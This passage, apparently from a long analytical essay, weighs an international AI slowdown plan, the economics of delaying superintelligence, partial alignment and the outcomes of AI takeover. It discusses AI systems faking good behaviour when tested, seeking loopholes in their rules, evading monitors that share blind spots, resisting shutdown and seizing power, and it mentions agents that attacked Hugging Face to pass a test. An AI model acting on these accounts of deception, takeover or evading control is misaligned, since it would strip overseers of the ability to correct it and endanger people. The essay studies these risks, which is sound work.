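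How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been without a deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deal that held would leave a 5% risk of catastrophe, and treat the 48% as the chance of a return to racing. A pessimist who puts the risk at 50% without a deal and 80% in the faster race should expect an overall risk of 41% with the deal, which is an improvement. An optimist who puts those two risks at 10% and 40% should expect 22%, more than twice the risk without a deal. So a pessimist can support Plan A even if it will probably collapse, but an optimist needs more confidence that it will last.

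One alternative is to limit the number of chips and let software improve slowly. If the deal failed, there would then be much less computing power for a race. But developers would have to get more ability out of smaller models, whose reasoning may be harder to read, and better software is easier for secret projects to steal than data centres are. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer but leans towards limiting chips first, because governments would find it far easier to allow more data centres later than to persuade people to destroy existing ones.

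### Who would hold the power?

Whoever enforces a slowdown gains a lot of power. Under Plan A, the participating governments would license AI chips, limit what AI systems could do and decide which algorithms were too dangerous to use. Other countries would receive a share of the benefits but have much less say. The United States and China might have to rely on each other to destroy any powerful data centres Europe built if Europe cheated.

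The authors reply that the race would concentrate power even more. Kokotajlo worries that one to three companies could take over most of the world's jobs while choosing their models' values in secret. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator, and everyone could see how the companies trained their models. This would help prevent a company from gaining secret control, but Friedman points out that it would do much less to stop the Chinese Communist Party from using AI to tighten its control at home.

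The plan would also change the balance of power between the United States and China. Forethought says that in the scenario, the United States has about 80% of the computing power before the deal and China has 8%. By 2040 these shares are 35% and 20%, and China has access to the same algorithms. Forethought fears that China could win a renewed race and leave the world under one dictator. It still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase this danger.

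A longer deal would probably need stricter enforcement, because better chips and algorithms might eventually let a small laboratory train a dangerous model. Alexander accepts that preventing this could require authoritarian-seeming measures or a general slowdown in economic progress. He therefore wants people to get what they need from the deal within a few decades.

### Waiting for wealth

A delay could also leave people poorer for longer. Irving thinks this loss would be modest because people have barely begun to use the AI systems they already have. Even if developers trained no new models for ten years, he expects people would keep finding better ways to use the existing ones. He admits there is a trade-off, since stronger models could do more, and probably more cheaply.

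Plan A would allow much faster growth than this. In the scenario, economies grow by up to 100% a year, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Everyone receives a dividend, which Alexander says rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to the equivalent of $1.6 million in 2035, so he thinks the plan would offer more than most opponents of a slowdown expect from a race. These figures are very speculative. But if expert-level AI turned out to be much less useful than Plan A assumes, a race to build it would bring less wealth too.

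Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. They divide the overall risk into four chances: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over the most important decisions (p₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (p₃), and that goals which start out right later go wrong and nobody can correct them (p₄):

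p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each chance is 50%, the overall risk is 19%. If extra time reduced only the last two chances to 25% each, the overall risk would fall to 11%.

Their model adds up human welfare over time, giving later years less weight. They conclude that a society with realistic *risk aversion*, here meaning that extra wealth matters less as people get richer, should pay a great deal to avoid extinction. If it couldn't get rid of the risk, it might do better not to build transformative AI.

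A simplified version with invented numbers shows why risk aversion matters so much. Suppose AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 20% a year, but might kill everyone at the start. Let c be consumption compared with today's level. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that would be worth accepting:

| Welfare in a year | Later years count 2% less each year | Later years count 5% less each year |
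|---|---|---|
| 6 + ln(c), which has no upper limit | 56% | 36% |
| 7 − 1/c, which can never exceed 7 | 6% | 8% |

In the first row, every doubling of consumption makes people better off by the same amount, so it can be worth risking a lot for enormous wealth. Discounting later years more heavily lowers the acceptable risk, because most of the wealth comes later. In the second row, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. People then have much more to lose by dying than to gain from becoming extremely rich, and the discount rate makes little difference. Growiec and Prettner likewise find that only welfare without an upper limit could overturn their main conclusion.

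Delay seems to sacrifice fairly little welfare on these assumptions. Even if AI were perfectly safe, postponing it by a year would reduce total future welfare by only about 1% in the first row and 0.2% in the second, at the lower discount rate. But this calculation treats the benefits of AI as extra consumption, and superintelligence might also save lives.

### Waiting for cures

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that developing superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He supposes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could cure ageing and extend this to 1,400. If the only choice were between building it now and never building it, it would increase people's expected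 lifespan as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%:

acceptable risk = 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would give 33%.

These figures do not show that people should hurry, because they could also build superintelligence later. An average of 40 years left means roughly a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Ignoring the small value of the extra year itself, it is worth waiting another year as long as:

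fall in risk over the year > 2.5% × (1 − present risk)

If the chance of alignment being ready follows the logarithmic formula from earlier, and everyone dies if it isn't ready, the best time to build superintelligence is after about 15 years. Even someone who would accept a 97% risk of everyone dying rather than never have superintelligence should want a longer delay than Plan A's.

The 2.5% figure also overstates the harm of waiting in the early years. By Bostrom's own count of deaths, about 0.8% of people die each year. At that rate, the best wait would be about 35 years, though the death rate among people alive today would rise as they got older.

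In Bostrom's own calculations, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts out very high and falls slowly, as in this example. He finds that a short wait is best both when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. A higher discount rate favours waiting if superintelligence would only make life longer, but can favour hurrying if it would also make life much better.

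Bostrom thinks the most useful pause would come once developers had a system ready to deploy. They could then study that system directly, with help from AI, and make rapid progress for a few weeks or months, followed by slower progress for about another year and even slower progress after that. In many of his scenarios, people do best by reaching this point quickly and then pausing for between a few months and a few years. Under Plan A, the main pause also comes when capable AI can help, but with a less powerful system. Bostrom's version would let researchers study the real system, but that system would be far more dangerous to keep during the pause. He also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

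Waiting would be worse for people who are old or seriously ill, so they have more reason than the young and healthy to want superintelligence soon. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now. Anyone who thinks it matters whether future generations exist should accept much less risk, since extinction would prevent all of them from living. Bostrom leaves the question of future generations for later work and notes in a preface that his analysis omits other important factors.

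Medical progress during the pause could greatly reduce the risk of death from waiting. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Plan A's supporters expect advances of this kind, and Alexander talks of curing cancer by 2035 without superintelligence. Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world.

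## Would a partial solution to alignment hold?

Even with extra time, people may reach the danger date with methods that only partly work. *Partial alignment* is alignment that holds for some systems, situations or goals but not for all that matter. A method might work on AI systems up to human level and fail on stronger ones. It might produce systems that reliably follow rules without caring about people, or systems that have no reason to harm anyone. Or it might work almost every time, but no one could guarantee that it always will. How useful any of these methods would be depends on what people ask the systems to do and how long the method has to keep working.

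### Alignment up to human level

AI systems that are safe only up to human level would be most valuable for helping to make stronger ones safe. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that human researchers should concentrate on systems of intermediate ability, which could do much of the work on the next generation. If those systems followed instructions about as reliably as today's chatbots do, he thinks people could safely get an enormous amount of work out of them, including alignment research. A few copies might go rogue when they met something very strange, but the rest could help deal with them.

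Carlsmith wrote his plan eight months before hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. It works only if most copies of the AI keep following instructions when a few go wrong, and that is less likely if they all share the same weakness.

In a talk at the University of Texas, Carlsmith (2025) said that to extend good behaviour from safe situations to dangerous ones, developers must also make sure that a system isn't faking and give it instructions that rule out seizing power. He guesses that faking is the hardest problem. The instructions are probably the easiest part, because most kinds of rogue behaviour, such as killing people or sabotaging research, are obviously bad.

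Carlsmith thinks testing could give people at least as much confidence in an AI system as they have in another person. He is sure that his friend Bob would not shoot him if he handed Bob a gun, although Bob has never had the chance. Researchers can test an AI system in vastly more situations than they could test Bob. But Carlsmith would not want any human to have the option of taking over the world, so this level of trust is enough only while an AI system's opportunities are limited.

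He therefore advises developers never to make a system more capable and give it new opportunities for takeover at the same time. They should improve it somewhere safe, study it there, and only then deploy it. Success with the first dangerous system would not be enough, because developers would have to "get it right all the other tries too".

### Obedience without shared values

Barak wants AI systems to follow written rules rather than act on their own view of what is good. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, he suggests that they interpret unclear rules as a jury of ordinary people would. The logician Kurt Gödel claimed to have found a contradiction in the US Constitution that would allow a dictatorship. Barak wants AI systems that can spot such a loophole but are reasonable enough not to use it.

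Barak measures reliability in "nines". A system that complies 99.9% of the time has three nines, and commercial aviation has about seven. For high-stakes uses, he wants developers to be able to add as many nines as they need by spending more on safety. He admits that nobody yet knows how to do this, or how to keep a system compliant when hostile people control part of what it reads.

How reliable AI systems need to be depends on how often they get the chance to do terrible damage. With a million such chances a year, 99.99999% reliability (seven nines) would still allow a failure about once a decade. Keeping the risk to 0.1% a year would take nine nines.

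Carlsmith argues that compliance might leave more room for error than shared values would. If people built a "sovereign" AI, one they trusted to run the world without correction, small errors in its values could be disastrous because it would act on those values with enormous power and nobody could fix them. An AI that follows instructions does not need to have exactly the right values, as long as it turns down opportunities to seize power.

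In Carlsmith's account, that choice depends on four things: how much the system wants what power would bring (ambition), how content it is with the best permitted option (satisfaction), how much it dislikes the forbidden action itself (inhibition), and how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt (failure aversion). If p is its chance of success, a simple version of the condition for good behaviour is:

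p × ambition < satisfaction + inhibition + (1 − p) × failure aversion

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has an ambition of 100, a satisfaction of 10, an inhibition of 20 and a failure aversion of 50. It will behave as long as its chance of a successful takeover is below about 53%. If that chance rose to 90%, its inhibition would have to be above 75 to stop it from trying. Fairly weak good motives may be enough while a takeover is difficult but could fail once it becomes easy.

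Some tasks also require less ambition than others. A system with short-term goals could watch other systems for suspicious behaviour or help with alignment research, and would have little use for power. A system told to make as much money as possible over ten years would have more use for power, because gaining influence early would help it make more money later, so developers would have to give it much stronger inhibitions.

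Carlsmith wants these inhibitions to apply to actions rather than results. A system that tried to minimise the number of lies might tell one today to prevent five tomorrow, whereas a system that refused to lie would not. In the same way, a system should obey an instruction to shut down now, even though it will be unable to obey later ones.

The system might still find a way around its rules. If it won't lie, for example, it might look for a route to power that involves no lying, a difficulty that Carlsmith calls the *nearest unblocked neighbour*. It might also build a second system that would lie. Developers could give the rule against lying more weight, but too much weight could make the system useless, because it would try to rule out every tiny chance of saying something false.

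Carlsmith doubts that a system has to think like a human to be safe. Image-recognition models sometimes fail on doctored pictures that would not fool a person, yet they recognise cats well enough for everyday use. Likewise, a system might be guided by a strange variant of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", and still be honest whenever it matters. But unlike an image model, a system with a long-term goal has a reason to search for cases in which schmonesty permits a lie.

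Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic when he wrote the essay, says that relying on strange, smarter-than-human systems to refuse power seems "extremely dangerous". If people have to do it, he says, they should move on to something better as fast as they can.

### No reason to harm anyone

Humanity could also survive if powerful AI systems had no interest in it. Cappelen and colleagues call this "AI indifference" and imagine systems that care only about obscure mathematics, or that leave Earth to explore space. Some versions of this scenario would leave people alive but powerless, which many would not count as success.

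Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people would manage to build AI that is indifferent to humans, though this sounds easy. Companies want AI workers that help them beat their competitors, so they will deliberately build systems whose goals conflict with some people's interests. Even a system devoted to mathematics would need computers and electricity that people also want, and it might resist an attempt to switch it off.

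If a company built an indifferent system and it flew off into space without hurting anybody, the company would have nothing to sell, so it would try to build a system that stayed and did something useful. This is perhaps the best objection to indifference as a long-term solution, because it applies even if the first attempt goes perfectly.

A system might be useful and still have little to gain from harming people if its wants are easy to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* recommends that developers consider satisfying such wants as long as they haven't caught the system behaving dangerously. For example, developers could easily give a high score to a system that wanted one, which would raise what Carlsmith calls the system's satisfaction. This might work on agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, which were trying to pass a test. It would work much less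 well on a system that always wanted a little more, or that wanted enough power to ensure nobody could ever take its high score away.

Cappelen and colleagues also suggest treating AI systems as partners and giving them rights, so that they have less reason to fight. Such a bargain could help while each side had something the other needed, but a system strong enough to take whatever it wanted would have less reason to keep the bargain.

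### When 95% is close to nothing

In "Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?", part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that alignment does not have to be perfect. They say an AI system could in principle be built with some tolerance for error, "if you know what you're doing", but they think today's researchers are nowhere near that point. They conclude that partial alignment is "still likely to be catastrophic", and that a system that acts nicely 95% of the time need not lead to a good outcome.

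If a system behaves well 95% of the time, the harm it does depends heavily on when it misbehaves. An accountant who makes small mistakes on one day in twenty is a nuisance, but one who is honest for years and then empties the company's account can ruin the company. A system that misbehaved only when it could get away with a takeover might score far above 95% in tests, because the tests would give it no real opportunity to take over.

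Losing one part of a good future may also make the other parts worthless. Suppose people need 20 things to live well, and a superintelligence provides 19 of them perfectly. If each counted separately and equally, the result would be 95% as good as it could be. But if the missing one were breathable air, the other 19 would be worth nothing. A very powerful system could easily cause a loss like this, because it might use up whatever it didn't value to get more of what it did.

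Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument does not depend on AI improving suddenly. In their book's main story, the systems that cause a catastrophe are not far above human level, so alignment that held only up to human level would leave little margin. Slower progress would also not remove the gap they see between AI that is too weak to kill everyone and AI that is able to, which they think even a mature science would struggle to bridge.

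Carlsmith wrote his essay partly as a reply to the book. He accepts that a superintelligence with slightly wrong long-term goals would create a nearly worthless world if it pursued them as hard as it could. But he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly show that an AI system's motives will produce odd behaviour in *some* situations. To predict disaster, they would have to show that the motives lead the system to try to seize power in the situations it actually encounters. He says Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a system people can correct is a better goal for now than one with perfect values, but expect attempts to build it to fail as well.

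People can tolerate errors that they notice and can undo, and errors by many separate systems if those errors are independent. Suppose three AI systems decide by majority vote whether to block an action, and each misses 5% of the dangerous ones. Only about 0.7% of dangerous actions get through if the systems' mistakes are independent, but 5% do if the three are copies with the same blind spot. People cannot tolerate even one error if it gives a system lasting control.

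Carlsmith's case is therefore good for systems near human level, as long as people and other systems can still stop the ones that go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares's case is more convincing for a superintelligence, because there might be nobody left to stop it.

### Small risks over long periods

A method that usually works can look safe for decades and still fail in the end. If the risk of catastrophe is the same every year and each year is independent, then:

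P(surviving T years) = (1 − yearly risk)^T

| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving a century | Chance of surviving a millennium |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 37% |
| 1% at first, halving every decade | 82% | 82% |

If the risk of extinction were 1% a year, humanity would probably not survive a century. At 0.1% a year, it would probably survive a century but not a thousand years. If the risk started at 1% a year and halved every decade, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 82%, and half of the danger would come in the first ten years.

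A partial solution can therefore work as a temporary measure, provided that the risk keeps falling while people rely on it. The risk doesn't have to halve every decade. If it were 1% in the first year, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third and so on, people would have a 93% chance of surviving for a thousand years. They would be in trouble if the risk stopped falling while it was still well above zero.

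These figures are based on an independent risk each year, but a stated risk may partly reflect ignorance. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an alignment method is sound and a 50% chance that it leaves a risk of 2% a year. The risk in the first year is 1%, as in the top row of the table. But the chance of surviving a century is 57% rather than 37%, and after a thousand years it is still about 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the method is sound and leaves no risk. Anyone who puts the risk at 1% a year should say how much of it comes from chance and how much from not knowing whether the method works.

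### What could stop the risk from falling

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that human oversight could keep misaligned systems under control for the few thousand years they have in mind. Most safeguards depend on something fallible, such as a person who has to notice the danger or a switch that has to work. Small risks add up over time, while AI systems grow stronger and old safeguards may stop working. Safeguards would therefore have to be almost perfect, a standard Cappelen and colleagues call the *perfection barrier*. For safeguards to have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, their risk of failure would have to average about one in 9,500 a year.

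Cappelen and colleagues argue that safety and capability will not improve in step, so there will be periods when AI systems have a new ability that existing safeguards cannot handle. They call this *equilibrium fluctuation*. Even if people are safe most of the time, enough of these periods could destroy humanity. This is their response to the suggestion that stronger AI systems could also build stronger safeguards, perhaps quickly enough for the risk to fall towards zero.

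If new abilities interrupt a decline in risk, the effect on long-term survival depends on whether the dangerous periods get milder. Suppose the ordinary risk starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, but every 30 years a new ability adds a one-time 2% risk before people bring it under control. The chance of surviving a thousand years would be 82% without these episodes and 42% with them. If each episode were half as dangerous as the one before, the chance would be 79%.

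Cappelen and colleagues do not show that the episodes would stay equally dangerous. People might get better at handling new abilities with practice, or the most dangerous abilities might come early. But they argue that people would be tempted to trade away any safety they gain. Developers with a perfectly controlled system, for example, would find it hard to resist giving up a little control to make it much more powerful. AI companies have already behaved like this. They had useful systems with almost no chance of causing serious harm, and went on to build more powerful ones.

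That describes companies in a race very well, but people could choose differently, and a thousand years is a long time to assume that they won't. The perfection barrier is a strong argument against a plan to contain misaligned systems forever, but a much weaker one against containing them for ten years while researchers look for something better. At a 1% risk each year, the chance of surviving those ten years would be about 90%.

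### Can anyone solve alignment once and for all?

In November 2026, Großmann argued that alignment can't be solved once and for all. One reason is that people disagree about values and change their minds, sometimes because of AI itself. If millions of people talk to AI systems every day, they may come to accept AI decisions that they would refuse now, and a system could end up matching people's values partly because it had changed them. Facts also change, so help with a protein for a new medicine could be harmless today but dangerous later if a new germ turned out to depend on a similar protein.

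This is a good reason not to fix an AI system's values forever. It matters less for the narrower aim of preventing a takeover, because people who agree on little else can mostly agree that they don't want AI systems to seize power.

Großmann also argues that nobody can generally guarantee that a system will meet even a fixed target. He relies on theorems about how hard it is to check computer programs. Verifying simple properties of one common type of neural network is *NP-complete*, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. A network of this type with 300 units, each of which can be on or off, has about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of on and off states. Checking whether an idealised machine with unlimited memory is aligned on every possible input is *undecidable*, which means that no method, however slow, will always give the right answer. By another theorem, no method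 can always correctly decide, while a sufficiently general program runs, whether its next action will cause harm.

As Großmann acknowledges, these theorems concern the worst case. They rule out a method that works for every possible system, but a developer has to check only the system it wants to use, and can try to design one that is easy to check. The researchers who proved the NP-completeness result in 2017 also verified safety properties of real aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 such units. Real computers have limited memory, so undecidability does not strictly apply to them, although no one could search all the states of a large one.

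Today's leading models are far larger than those aircraft networks, and nobody knows how to write "does not seek power" as a mathematical property. These are more immediate obstacles to a proof than the theorems. Großmann adds that even a plan for guaranteed safety like Dalrymple's would depend on an accurate description of the outside world.

The worst case matters more when somebody is looking for it. An image model may run for years without receiving a picture that fools it, unless an attacker makes one. Großmann cites researchers who built language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful requests from innocent ones. Hostile users already search for requests that get past filters, and a misaligned system might search for gaps in its own restrictions. We can therefore learn little from the theorems about how often a well-meaning system will fail by accident, but they are a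 strong reason not to rely on one filter or monitor to stop a clever opponent.

Großmann separately argues against the view that approximate alignment is good enough. Rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times, and they could also spread if systems copied themselves or if competition favoured systems that broke the rules. Spreading is the greater worry for humanity's survival, because people can repair many small, unconnected failures, but a failure that copies itself could grow from a small mistake into a large one before anyone reacts.

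Systems that meet their targets could still cause harm in combination with the institutions that use them. Großmann gives the example of software that sends more police to areas with more recorded crime. Even if every record is accurate, the extra officers record more crime there, so the software sends still more of them. Aligning the software better with its instructions would not break this loop. Someone would have to notice it and change how the police used the system.

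Großmann criticises MIRI for wanting to stop AI development until researchers have solved the alignment problem, because he thinks they may never solve it. If "solved" meant a guarantee for every situation, such a pause might last forever. But governments could instead ask for strong evidence that a particular system was safe for particular uses, and the theorems do not rule out such evidence. They would need new evidence whenever the system or its surroundings changed. Großmann would spend money on making institutions more resilient without waiting for a guarantee or such evidence, since AI systems are already in use and some of the harm will come from systems that pass every test.

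## How much human autonomy could survive without full success?

If alignment comes too late or only partly succeeds, people may still survive, with anywhere from almost no freedom to nearly as much as they have now. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish four bad outcomes. *Extinction* leaves no humans. In *near-extinction*, the population falls drastically and stays low for thousands of years. In a *loss of autonomy*, AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own future. In a *loss of control*, AI systems hold political power but may leave people considerable freedom in their private lives.

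Cappelen and colleagues say that humanity fails to survive in the first three cases but not in the fourth. A fifth possibility is that people stay in charge but depend on AI for nearly everything. From worst to best, the outcomes look roughly like this:

| Outcome | Who decides | What people can refuse | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No human | Nothing | No |
| Near-extinction | AI systems, or the survivors if AI leaves them alone | Little or a lot, depending on who decides | Only if nothing stops the population from recovering |
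| Loss of autonomy | AI systems, even in private matters | Almost nothing | No |
| Loss of control | AI systems in politics, people in private life | A job, a partner or a belief, but not a law | Only if the AI systems agree |
| Human control with heavy dependence | People, mostly on AI advice | Anything in principle, but often at a high price | Yes, while they can still manage without AI |
| Full success | People, with AI they can trust and correct | Anything | Yes |

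The order of the second and third rows is debatable, because one is about how many people survive and the other is about how free they are. If ten million free survivors grew in number by 1% a year, there would be eight billion people again in under 700 years. If the population stayed low for thousands of years, something would probably be holding it down, and the survivors might not be very free.

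Some kinds of lost autonomy could be worse than extinction. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt mentions the unlikely case of an AI system that threatens to mistreat people to pressure somebody who cares about them.

### Living under AI rule

Cappelen and colleagues imagine AI systems seizing Earth and leaving people in something like a wildlife refuge. Animals in a refuge may eat better and live longer than those outside, but the wardens decide how many to keep and where to put the fence. People might likewise have pleasant lives but no say over anything that mattered. Cappelen and colleagues accept that on some definitions this would not fully count as survival.

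In a happier version, AI systems run the world's governments and otherwise leave people alone. People could marry, study, quarrel and make music as they do now, but they could not vote the AI systems out. Cappelen and colleagues think one advantage of this arrangement is that people would be too weak to threaten the AI systems, which would therefore have less reason to fight them. By sparing people, the AI systems would give up only the resources people used. But people could not stop the AI systems from taking those resources later.

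People might even come to worship the AI systems. Cappelen and colleagues point out that religious believers don't feel that their lives are nightmares, even when they find their gods' actions incomprehensible. But many believers today can change their minds, leave their church or found another. If an AI system had shaped people's beliefs to keep them content, their contentment would be little evidence that they were free. Greenblatt goes further and counts it as killing everyone if an AI rewires their brains to make them approve of it.

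Escape would give people more freedom than a refuge would, because they could govern themselves. They might settle on Mars, live on spaceships that keep moving away from the AI systems, or find a planet where people can live but machines break down. But a small group of escapees would leave almost everyone else behind, which is why Cappelen and colleagues note that some versions of this story are also near-extinction scenarios. The AI systems would also have a reason to chase the escapees, since people who had built one superintelligence might build another.

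### Would AI systems spare people?

All these stories require AI systems to leave people alive when they could easily kill them. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a system indifferent to people would kill them. It could use the energy in plants and animals, and it could also surround the Sun with solar collectors, which would freeze Earth even if the system never attacked anyone. People could also build a rival superintelligence, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever.

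Soares thinks people can't rely on being useful, because a system powerful enough to take them apart could use the material to make something more useful. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and many of those left are alive because somebody likes horses. An AI system that liked having people around would spare them too. But Soares thinks making a system care even slightly about people is almost as hard as solving alignment completely.

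Christiano replied below the essay that Soares had not asked how much a system would lose by sparing people. He guessed that killing everyone would gain it something like a billionth to a trillionth more resources. The main loss from sparing people would be delay, because the fastest possible industrial growth would wreck the environment they need. He thought that keeping Earth habitable would slow the system by more like a month than a year. If it planned to use the universe's resources for ten billion years, a month would be one part in 120 billion.

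If sparing humanity took only a trillionth of an AI system's resources, very weak kindness might be enough. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving nature, helping strangers and honouring gods that most people don't believe in. Christiano saw no good reason to be confident that an AI system would lack such preferences entirely. He put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%, rather than 99%.

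In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky replies that a superintelligence would still need a reason to spare Earth, even if doing so took very little of its resources. Earth intercepts about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and he will not send anyone $77 just because he can afford it.

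The comparison is a good reply to the claim that people are safe simply because space is big. It is less convincing as a prediction, because Arnault would be turning down one person out of eight billion, and sending $77 to each of them would cost more than three times his fortune. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point in the discussion of his essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. He argues that rich people can't afford to help with every problem of a given kind, but there is only one humanity, and an AI system would be unlikely to overlook it.

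Nesov thinks AI systems might pick up enough concern for people from human writing. By analogy, people who discovered a civilisation of intelligent octopuses would probably not let it die out if they could save it with little effort or risk. One reader objected that humans have a bad record with endangered species and indigenous peoples, and that one has to want something enough to make it happen. That record is bad mostly where people stood to gain from the harm, which fits Christiano's view that it matters how much one has to give up to help. But an AI system trying to use Earth's resources quickly would also stand to gain from harming people.

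### Counting the dead

Greenblatt has tried to put numbers on all this. He guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, there would be about a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average:

expected deaths = 25% + 75% × 35% ≈ 51%

That is about four billion people. He thinks most of the extinction risk comes from industrial growth. He puts an 85% chance on AI systems having at least a small reason to keep people alive, and an 80% chance on a small reason being enough, for a combined chance of about 70%.

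A small reason might not be enough for an impatient system. If it valued everything 1% less for each month it had to wait, it would lose ten million times as much from a month's delay as from giving up a billionth of its resources. A small reason might also not be enough if many AI systems were racing each other and any that slowed down would lose. Or a system might never act on the reason, as people often don't act on things they care about only slightly.

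People could also die during the takeover. A fairly weak AI system might have to kill many people to win, or might threaten to and then follow through. Christiano thinks war between AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, because a few days' advantage could matter enormously to a system fighting an equal. Soares expects such conflicts to be short, since he thinks a single system is more likely to gain a decisive lead. So they disagree about how a takeover would unfold as well as about the character of the systems.

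One of Greenblatt's readers agreed with much of his reasoning but put the chance that AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. Combined with Greenblatt's 80%, that gives an 8 to 12% chance that they would care a little and that this would be enough. The reader argued that if developers had got a system to care about real people, they would probably have aligned it well enough to prevent the takeover. A system that had only partly learned to care might prefer crude simulations of people who praised its work all day. Soares has a similar worry. He thinks an AI system is moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something *like* humans, but expects it to replace humans with a version it liked better.

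Nobody has evidence that could settle these numbers, because they concern the weakest preferences of systems that don't exist yet. Christiano's estimate of the resources needed to keep people alive is the strongest part of the optimistic case, and it makes near-certain extinction hard to defend. But an AI system's motive for keeping people alive might be too weak to give them a good life. Greenblatt thinks a system might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. Scanning their brains and running them as computer programs would take even fewer resources, perhaps a trillionth of what the system has.

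### A small share of the universe

Nesov thinks it likely that people will survive and live very well, much more comfortably than in a shelter, but that AI systems will keep almost all of the roughly four billion galaxies reachable from Earth. He calls this *permanent disempowerment*. Even a billionth of those resources would be a lot by present standards, since it would amount to about four galaxies, each with at least a hundred billion stars.

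He doubts that people would suffer much. Farmers treat chickens badly because they want cheap eggs, but a superintelligence would want nothing that people could produce. If it kept people at all, it would have little reason to treat them badly. By contrast, *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (Stock, 2026), an extract from Gregory Stock's book, argues that AI would have no need to get rid of people because they are incredibly useful. That might protect people for as long as AI systems needed human hands, but Nesov's example shows that being useful to somebody powerful can be dangerous.

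In Nesov's scenario, people lose out because of limits that nobody could later remove. They could never become as capable as the strongest AI systems, because that would take more matter and energy than they had. In the very distant future, when stars have burned out and resources run low, a civilisation with a small share of resources would have to shrink or stop sooner. Nesov therefore thinks people are in far too much of a hurry, because waiting even 1,000 years to build superintelligence safely could let them keep vastly more than giving up control within ten years.

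One commenter called the scenario a fragile balance, because AI systems would let people die out if they valued them slightly less and would share real power with them if they valued them slightly more. The balance may be less fragile, because keeping people alive would take far fewer resources than sharing the universe equally. A system could care about people a thousand times more than it needed to to spare them, and still give them only a millionth of what it had.

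### Losing control to obedient systems

People could also lose control without any takeover, even if every AI system did what its user asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can fill these roles, institutions can neglect people and still prosper.

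For instance, a company might replace its accountants and then its managers with AI because its rivals have done so. Its workers can no longer threaten to strike. The government gets less of its revenue from taxing wages and more from the owners of AI systems, so it listens more to those owners. It also needs fewer police officers and soldiers, who might have refused to fire on a crowd. People get more of their news, entertainment and companionship from AI, and find it harder to organise. Even though no AI system has disobeyed anyone, each change makes the next one harder to resist.

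Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each system with its developer's intentions would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. They think it could end in extinction, since people need a substantial share of the world's resources to flourish and might no longer be able to claim it. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz considers disempowerment the baseline outcome even if developers solve alignment in the narrow sense, and doubts that people would survive it for long.

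Irving shares part of this concern. Once machines can produce and consume everything themselves, he says, people may no longer matter to the economy, and markets alone would not guarantee them a good future. He therefore wants developers to treat people's access to resources, political influence and meaningful lives as goals of alignment. He is less worried that people will be left behind permanently, because he expects they will eventually be able to upload their minds and make themselves superintelligent too, though those who chose not to would be more or less irrelevant to the economy.

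An off switch might not do much to protect human autonomy. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) describes how people could lose power through competition in politics, business and culture even if they could still shut AI systems down. A government might have the legal right to switch off the AI that runs its hospitals and power grid but be unable to do so because thousands of people would die.

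People with obedient AI systems could ask them for help, an advantage they would not have in a takeover. Their AI advisers could warn them that they were losing influence and draft laws to stop it. But each person's adviser might correctly tell them to keep using AI as long as everyone else did. BetaKit reports that Christiano also sees risks in not using AI systems when other people, companies and countries do. To escape this pressure, people would have to agree on limits while they still had enough power to enforce them.

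Countries that live on oil show both the danger and a possible remedy. A government that sells oil needs its citizens' taxes less, and many such governments have ignored their citizens' wishes. Norway's government has not, and the country was already a strong democracy when it found oil. This suggests that people would do best to secure their rights before governments stop needing their citizens, although Norway still relies on human workers, officials and soldiers.

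Matthew Barnett raises a more basic objection in a comment on Kulveit and colleagues' paper. Groups often lose relative power as economies grow. The industrial revolution weakened the aristocracy, for example, and few people regret it. He suggests that it could be good, from an impartial point of view, if humans lost power gradually and peacefully.

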